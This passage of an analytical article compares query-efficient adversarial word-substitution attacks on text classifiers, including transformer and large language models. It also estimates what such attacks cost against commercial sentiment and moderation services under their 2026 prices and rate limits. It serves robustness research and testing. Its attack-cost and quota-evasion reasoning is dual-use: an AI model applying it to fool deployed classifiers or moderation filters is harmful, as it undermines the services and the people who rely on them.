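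The published algorithm for the sentence version edits only the first sentence it picks, so the attack fails if those edits don't change the label. The program used in the experiments must have edited other sentences too, because on IMDB reviews it succeeded against DistilBERT 98% of the time and changed 9% of the words. In a 12-sentence review, that is slightly more than all the words in an average sentence. Belde and colleagues don't describe how the program chose the other sentences.

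### Where the sentence stage saved queries

The table gives the average number of queries for flat ranking, then for the sentence version with thirds. DeBERTa is a later model of BERT's type, and the last four are language models that also generate text. The attacks had no edit limit, and the averages cover only successful attacks.

| Classifier | IMDB (215 words) | Yelp (157 words) | News items (43 words) |
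|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 425 → 362 | 329 → 319 | 153 → 164 |
| DeBERTa | 303 → 302 | 462 → 511 | 154 → 162 |
| GPT-2 | 593 → 443 | 355 → 382 | 156 → 168 |
| GPT-Neo | 462 → 445 | 323 → 307 | 153 → 162 |
| T5 | 412 → 368 | 525 → 559 | 171 → 180 |
| Llama 3 | 430 → 454 | not reported | 155 → 175 |

Text length made the clearest difference. The sentence version used fewer queries on five of the six classifiers for IMDB reviews, on two of five for Yelp reviews, and on none for news items. A news item of 43 words may have only two sentences, so choosing between them rules out few words. Splitting the text into halves or sixths did not reduce the number of queries on news items either. For DistilBERT, the count fell to 153, level with flat ranking, when splitting stopped at a fifth of the text instead of a tenth.

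The saving also depended on the classifier, even on IMDB. It was 25% for GPT-2, 15% for DistilBERT and close to zero for DeBERTa. On Llama 3, the most recent of the six classifiers, the sentence version took 436 to 459 queries, depending on the number of pieces, while flat ranking took 430.

Belde and colleagues report saving up to 25.82% of queries, and give as an example a fall from BinarySelect's 484 queries to 362. Compared with flat ranking, which most attacks use, the saving in that experiment is 15%.

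Some of the other figures are also doubtful. On Yelp reviews with DeBERTa, the sentence version took 403 queries with halves and 639 with sixths. That gap is surprisingly large, since the setting should only affect how the attack searches within a sentence. On film-review snippets, which are often a single sentence, the sentence version took more queries than flat ranking on four classifiers, but on DistilBERT it apparently took only 38, compared with 50 for flat ranking. The DistilBERT query counts and success rates are identical to those of ordinary Hybrid Select at all three settings, so they may be copies.

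The results for ordinary Hybrid Select help separate the effect of sentence boundaries from the effect of splitting in general. When splitting into thirds, it took 392 queries on IMDB reviews with DistilBERT, so about half of the 63-query reduction came without using sentence boundaries. On Yelp reviews, ordinary Hybrid Select used fewer queries than the sentence version on four of the five classifiers.

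A rough calculation suggests why the saving was much smaller than the 168 queries expected from searching two sentences. On an average IMDB review, flat ranking uses about 215 of its 425 queries to rank words and the other 210 to replace about 15 of them (7% of the text), or 14 queries per replaced word. The sentence version replaced about 19 words, so it probably spent around 60 more queries on replacements. It may have saved some 120 queries in ranking but lost half of that saving because it picked weaker words.

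Limiting the number of edits changes how the methods compare. With at most 15 edits on IMDB reviews, the sentence version took 128 queries per text against DistilBERT, compared with 279 for flat ranking, but its success rate was 41% instead of 56%. The saving looks larger if only successful attacks are counted, at 81 queries instead of 250. With failures included, the sentence version needed about 310 queries for each success and flat ranking about 500. The plain search by thirds, which ignores sentences, had the same success rate as the sentence version and took 133 queries. Under a tight limit, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from not ranking the whole review, however the attacker divides it.

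### Successors in 2025 and 2026

No independent replication of BinarySelect or Hybrid Select seems to have appeared by October 2026. The Hybrid Select paper comes closest because it also reports results for BinarySelect, but it shares an author with the BinarySelect paper. With at most 15 edits per review on IMDB and DistilBERT, BinarySelect again used about half as many queries as flat ranking and succeeded on 37% of the reviews, compared with 56% for flat ranking. Without an edit limit, BinarySelect again used more queries than flat ranking.

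Later work has mostly looked for other ways to reduce the number of queries. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, removed the ranking queries by preparing a dictionary of effective substitutions, such as "brainy" for "brilliant" in a favourable review. To build it, they attacked IMDB reviews that contained one of 200 common words and scored each substitution. A substitution scores higher the more it lowers the classifier's confidence and the more often it changes the label, and lower if it distorts the meaning.

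During an attack, the program divides the text into sentences or smaller parts and starts with those that contain high-scoring words. This is still a kind of sentence stage, but it takes no queries. The program then makes up to 30 substitutions and undoes the unnecessary ones.

Enhos and colleagues report a 99.7% success rate with an average of 27.49 queries, 30% fewer than TextFooler. TextFooler would then have averaged about 39 queries, too few even to rank the words of an average IMDB review, so the comparison must involve much shorter texts or a different way of counting queries.

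The average also excludes the queries used to build the dictionary. The paper gives conflicting totals for these, but even 100,000 attacks with one query each would outnumber the queries saved until the attacker had processed about 8,500 texts, at 12 fewer queries per text. An attacker can avoid these queries to the target by building the dictionary on a similar local model, which Enhos and colleagues also tested.

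Two attacks from 2026 move more of the work to the attacker's own computer. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) trains a program to attack local models and leaves the training queries out of its totals. *SEP-Attack* (2026) prepares texts on several local models and queries the target only to test the result. On IMDB reviews, it succeeded 85.4% and 97.9% of the time against two targets, compared with about 24% for the label-only HQA-Attack. SEP-Attack's rates are far higher than those for transferred reviews in the TextBugger experiments.

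Other researchers have abandoned confidence scores, along with the searches by halves and sentences. Liang and colleagues, whose PivotAttack uses only labels, argue that scoring words one at a time often picks out function words and misses phrases that matter as a unit. Hybrid Select has the same weakness in its last step, because it may find the piece that contains "not good" but then scores the two words separately.

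## What the search costs under 2026 prices and usage limits

Query counts don't reflect the difference in price between short and long texts. Commercial services charge by length, rounding each text up to a whole number of billing units. Depending on the service, querying one sentence may cost a quarter or half as much as querying the whole review. For a slightly shorter review, the two may cost the same.

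Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft, three of the companies whose services Li and colleagues attacked in 2018, still sell sentiment analysis. The table gives their terms as of August 2026, except for Microsoft's rate limit, which dates from December 2025.

| | Google Cloud | Amazon Comprehend | Azure Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing unit | 1,000 characters | 100 characters | 1,000 characters |
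| Minimum charge | 1 unit | 3 units | 1 unit |
| Price per unit | $0.001 | $0.0001 | about $0.001 |
| Free each month | 5,000 units | 50,000 units, for 12 months | 5,000 units |
| Requests per minute | 600 | varies | 1,000 |

Google Cloud almost certainly charges $1.00 per 1,000 units, with each unit covering 1,000 characters. Its *Cloud Natural Language pricing* page lists "$1.00" under "Price per 1,000-character unit", which would make flat ranking of the example review cost more than $400. However, *Harga Cloud Natural Language*, an Indonesian version of the page from September 2025, gives $0.0010 per unit. The price halves after a million units in a month and again after five million.

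The Azure price of $1.00 per 1,000 records is less certain because it comes from a reseller's page, *Azure Natural Language Processing*. Microsoft's *Add natural language capabilities with a single API call* explains the billing unit. Amazon's price comes from the worked examples in its own *Amazon Comprehend*. At these prices, each company's free allowance is worth $5 a month.

### Which services still return scores

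Azure still returns confidence scores, but in a different form. In 2018 it returned one number between 0 and 1, and Li and colleagues counted anything below 0.5 as negative. According to Microsoft, it now returns separate positive, neutral and negative scores that add up to 1, both for the whole text and for each sentence. One query can therefore replace the 12 separate sentence queries, provided that the service scores a sentence within a review much as it would score it alone.

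Azure's rule for labelling the whole text also affects the search. Azure labels a text "negative" if at least one sentence is negative and the rest are neutral, and "mixed" if it has both negative and positive sentences. Turning one neutral sentence positive can therefore change the label from "negative" to "mixed", but changing it to "positive" requires changing every negative sentence. TextBugger starts with the most negative sentence, which is probably a poor choice for either goal.

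Google's service returns a sentiment score instead of a probability for each label. In the 2018 tests, this score ran from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A search can use it like a probability, by looking for edits that move it toward the opposite end. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Analyzing Sentiment* also includes a score for each sentence.

The sample scores have only one decimal place, as does the 0.2 for the Gettysburg Address in Google Cloud's *Natural Language API Basics*. If real scores are also rounded to one decimal place, the rounding would hide most deletion scores in a long review. A step of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 is equivalent to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

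Amazon's service returned percentages in 2018, and AWS still listed its sentiment operations in July 2026. The calculations below assume that these operations still return scores. Microsoft plans to retire Azure's sentiment analysis on March 31, 2029.

### The billing unit changes which search is cheap

The example review has about 1,200 characters, or 100 per sentence. Flat ranking sends the review once and 216 copies, each with one word missing, for a total of about 259,000 characters. The sentence stage sends only 1,200 characters.

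Ranking the words of two sentences then takes 36 queries. These queries total about 43,000 characters if the attacker submits the whole review with one word deleted each time, and 3,400 if the attacker submits only the sentence that contained the word. TextBugger's formula can be read either way.

The table gives the cost of ranking under five ways of counting, each of which includes the query for the original review. The figures for halving are for an unfavourable case, in which finding ten words takes about twice as many queries as the average that Ghosh and Rusert measured.

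| What is counted | Flat ranking | Two-stage, whole review | Two-stage, sentence alone | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 217 | 49 | 49 | 111 |
| Characters | 259,000 | 45,000 | 5,800 | 127,000 |
| 100-character units | 2,604 | 456 | 60 | 1,300 |
| 100-character units, minimum 3 (Amazon) | 2,604 | 480 | 156 | 1,300 |
| 1,000-character units (Google, Azure) | 434 | 86 | 50 | 216 |

Sending only the sentence when testing word deletions takes 45 times fewer characters than flat ranking. But it uses only 17 times fewer billing units on Amazon and 9 times fewer on Google or Azure, because these services bill short requests as if they were longer. On Amazon, a 94-character sentence costs as much as a 300-character one.

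The saving shrinks further for short texts. If the review had 990 characters, every query on Google or Azure would cost one unit, so the two versions of the two-stage search would cost the same. On Amazon, they cost the same for any text of up to 300 characters, or about 54 words. The sentence stage can still save money on such short texts by reducing the number of queries, unless the text is a single sentence.

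Amazon's minimum charge dates back to at least December 2018, the month Li and colleagues published TextBugger, when TechTarget described the same 100-character units and 300-character minimum. In one of its examples, AWS charges one unit to check a 100-character comment for toxicity, although its general rule sets a minimum of three. If AWS does bill this way, short queries to its toxicity detector are cheaper than the rule suggests.

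Some services come closer to charging for the actual number of characters. Google Cloud bills text moderation, which flags harmful content, in 100-character units, with no minimum above one unit. Ranking the words of a 1,200-character comment would take 2,604 units ($1.30 at the September 2025 prices) with flat ranking and 60 units ($0.03) with the sentence-alone search.

AWS also rents capacity for classifiers that customers train themselves. The smallest unit processes 100 characters per second and costs $0.0005 per second, with a one-minute minimum. Flat ranking would take 43 minutes and again cost about $1.30, while the sentence-alone search would just fit within the one-minute minimum and cost $0.03.

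### The price of one review

For ten edits with five versions each, the replacement step adds 50 queries of about 1,200 characters. These queries cost $0.10 on Google or Azure and $0.06 on Amazon, whichever search the attacker uses. The next table gives the price of the ranking step, then of the whole attack. The times assume the attacker sends queries at the highest steady rate allowed.

| | Flat ranking | Two-stage, whole review | Two-stage, sentence alone | Halving |
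|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries in total | 267 | 99 | 99 | 161 |
| Characters in total | 319,000 | 105,000 | 66,000 | 187,000 |
| Google or Azure | $0.43, $0.53 | $0.09, $0.19 | $0.05, $0.15 | $0.22, $0.32 |
| Amazon | $0.26, $0.32 | $0.05, $0.11 | $0.02, $0.08 | $0.13, $0.19 |
| Time on Google | 27 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Time on Azure | 16 seconds | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 10 seconds |

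There is no time for Amazon because AWS adjusts its limit on real-time requests dynamically.

Once the attacker uses a two-stage search, trying replacement words costs more than ranking. For TextFooler, which tries many synonyms, the 1,134 queries for an average IMDB review would cost about $2.27 on Google. Ranking only the words in two sentences would save about $0.35.

The table also assumes that every search needs ten edits. At two units per query on Google, each success in the Hybrid Select experiments with at most 15 edits per IMDB review would have cost about $0.62 with the sentence version and $1.00 with flat ranking. This 38% saving is much smaller than the 65% in the table.

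All three searches fit within one minute's allowance on Google or Azure, so an attacker rarely has to space out queries, and the time for one review depends mainly on response time. With flat ranking, the attacker can send all the ranking queries at once. With halving, the attacker has to wait for the result of each split before choosing the next, and finding ten words can take up to 55 splits. If each response took one second, flat ranking with ten edits would take about 11 seconds and halving up to 65 seconds.

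Sending several texts in one request has a similar effect. Microsoft accepts up to ten texts in each sentiment request, so flat ranking needs 22 requests to rank the words and ten to replace them, 32 in total. Halving may need 65 because each split produces only two texts to send. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether its rate limit counts texts or requests. If it counts requests, flat ranking is faster than halving, although it still costs more.

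### Testing 1,000 texts

A company that wants to know how easily a classifier breaks has to attack many texts. These are the costs for 1,000 reviews like the example, before the free allowance:

| | Flat ranking | Two-stage, whole review | Two-stage, sentence alone | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking on Google or Azure | $434 | $86 | $50 | $216 |
| Replacement on Google or Azure | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
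| Total on Google or Azure | $534 | $186 | $150 | $316 |
| Total on Amazon | $320 | $108 | $76 | $190 |
| Time on Google | 7.4 hours | 2.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Time on Azure | 4.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.7 hours | 2.7 hours |

These sums are small for a company that runs one test. If it tested Google's service every month with four different attacks, flat ranking would cost about $19,000 a year and the two-stage search on the whole review about $9,000. The gap in cost is proportionally smaller than the gap in queries because flat ranking would use enough units to earn a volume discount.

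### Language models as classifiers

A large language model can give a confidence score if its provider returns token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigns to the words or word fragments it might write next. The operator can then compare the probability of "negative" with that of "positive". Without token probabilities, the attacker has only the label. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) used a label-only attack on ChatGPT and other language models.

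The cost of a search also depends on the length of the classification instructions, because the operator has to send them to the model with every query. Suppose they are 100 words long and the provider charges by length without rounding. Flat ranking of the example review then sends about 68,000 words and the sentence-alone search about 6,000, a ratio of about 11, compared with 45 without instructions. Long instructions therefore reduce the ratio, as a minimum charge does.

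### Do prices and limits stop anyone?

An attacker with one text can ignore the prices and usage limits. With flat ranking and ten edits per review, the free monthly allowance covers nine reviews on Google and 15 on Amazon. With the two-stage search on the whole review, it covers 26 on Google and 46 on Amazon. Price matters only for much slower searches. At one unit per query, the particle swarm search in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark would cost about $62 on Google for each successful attack on a Yelp review under the loosest rules.

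Rate limits are no more of an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues justified a budget of 100 queries per text partly by pointing out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning models, typically limited free users to 200 calls a minute. But that limit applies per minute rather than per text, so an attacker could still run flat ranking with ten edits in 80 seconds.

An attacker with thousands of texts faces a real cost, though it grows more slowly than the number of texts. On Google, 10,000 reviews would cost about $3,080 (31 cents each) with flat ranking and $1,425 (14 cents each) with the two-stage search on the whole review. Either price is low if a changed label is worth several dollars, but far too high if it is worth a fraction of a cent. At Google's limit of 800,000 requests a day, the flat search would take more than three days. The attacker could reduce the cost and time by first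 trying texts prepared on a local model.

Prices matter more when a service also adds noise to its scores. In the earlier example, the attacker had to repeat every query 32 times. This raises the cost of attacking one review on Google to about $17 with flat ranking and $6 with the two-stage search. For 1,000 reviews, flat ranking costs about $6,000 and takes about eleven days, while the two-stage search costs about $3,200 and takes about four days. Volume discounts limit the increase, so 32 times as many queries cost only about 11 times as much with flat ranking.

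These prices apply only if the attacker can rent the same classifier the target uses. A company's private spam filter has no published price, and it may allow far fewer queries.

The published limits were not designed to stop such searches. Google Cloud describes its quotas as a way to share capacity fairly and prevent overloads. The quotas apply per project, and customers can request increases. A limit strict enough to stop an attack would hurt honest testers more than attackers. With a limit of 100 queries a day per account, an attacker could still run a two-stage search on one review every day, but a tester who ran it on 1,000 reviews would need 990 days.

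Testers would also exceed a limit on near-copies of the same text, but the provider could exempt those who identify themselves. Testers could also use Microsoft's sentiment analysis container, a software package that customers run on their own computers. One version works without a connection to Microsoft, and the smaller of its two yearly plans covers 36 million text records, enough to run a flat-ranking test on 1,000 reviews more than 60 times. But an attacker could buy the same package, and Microsoft can't detect near-copies in queries that never reach its servers.
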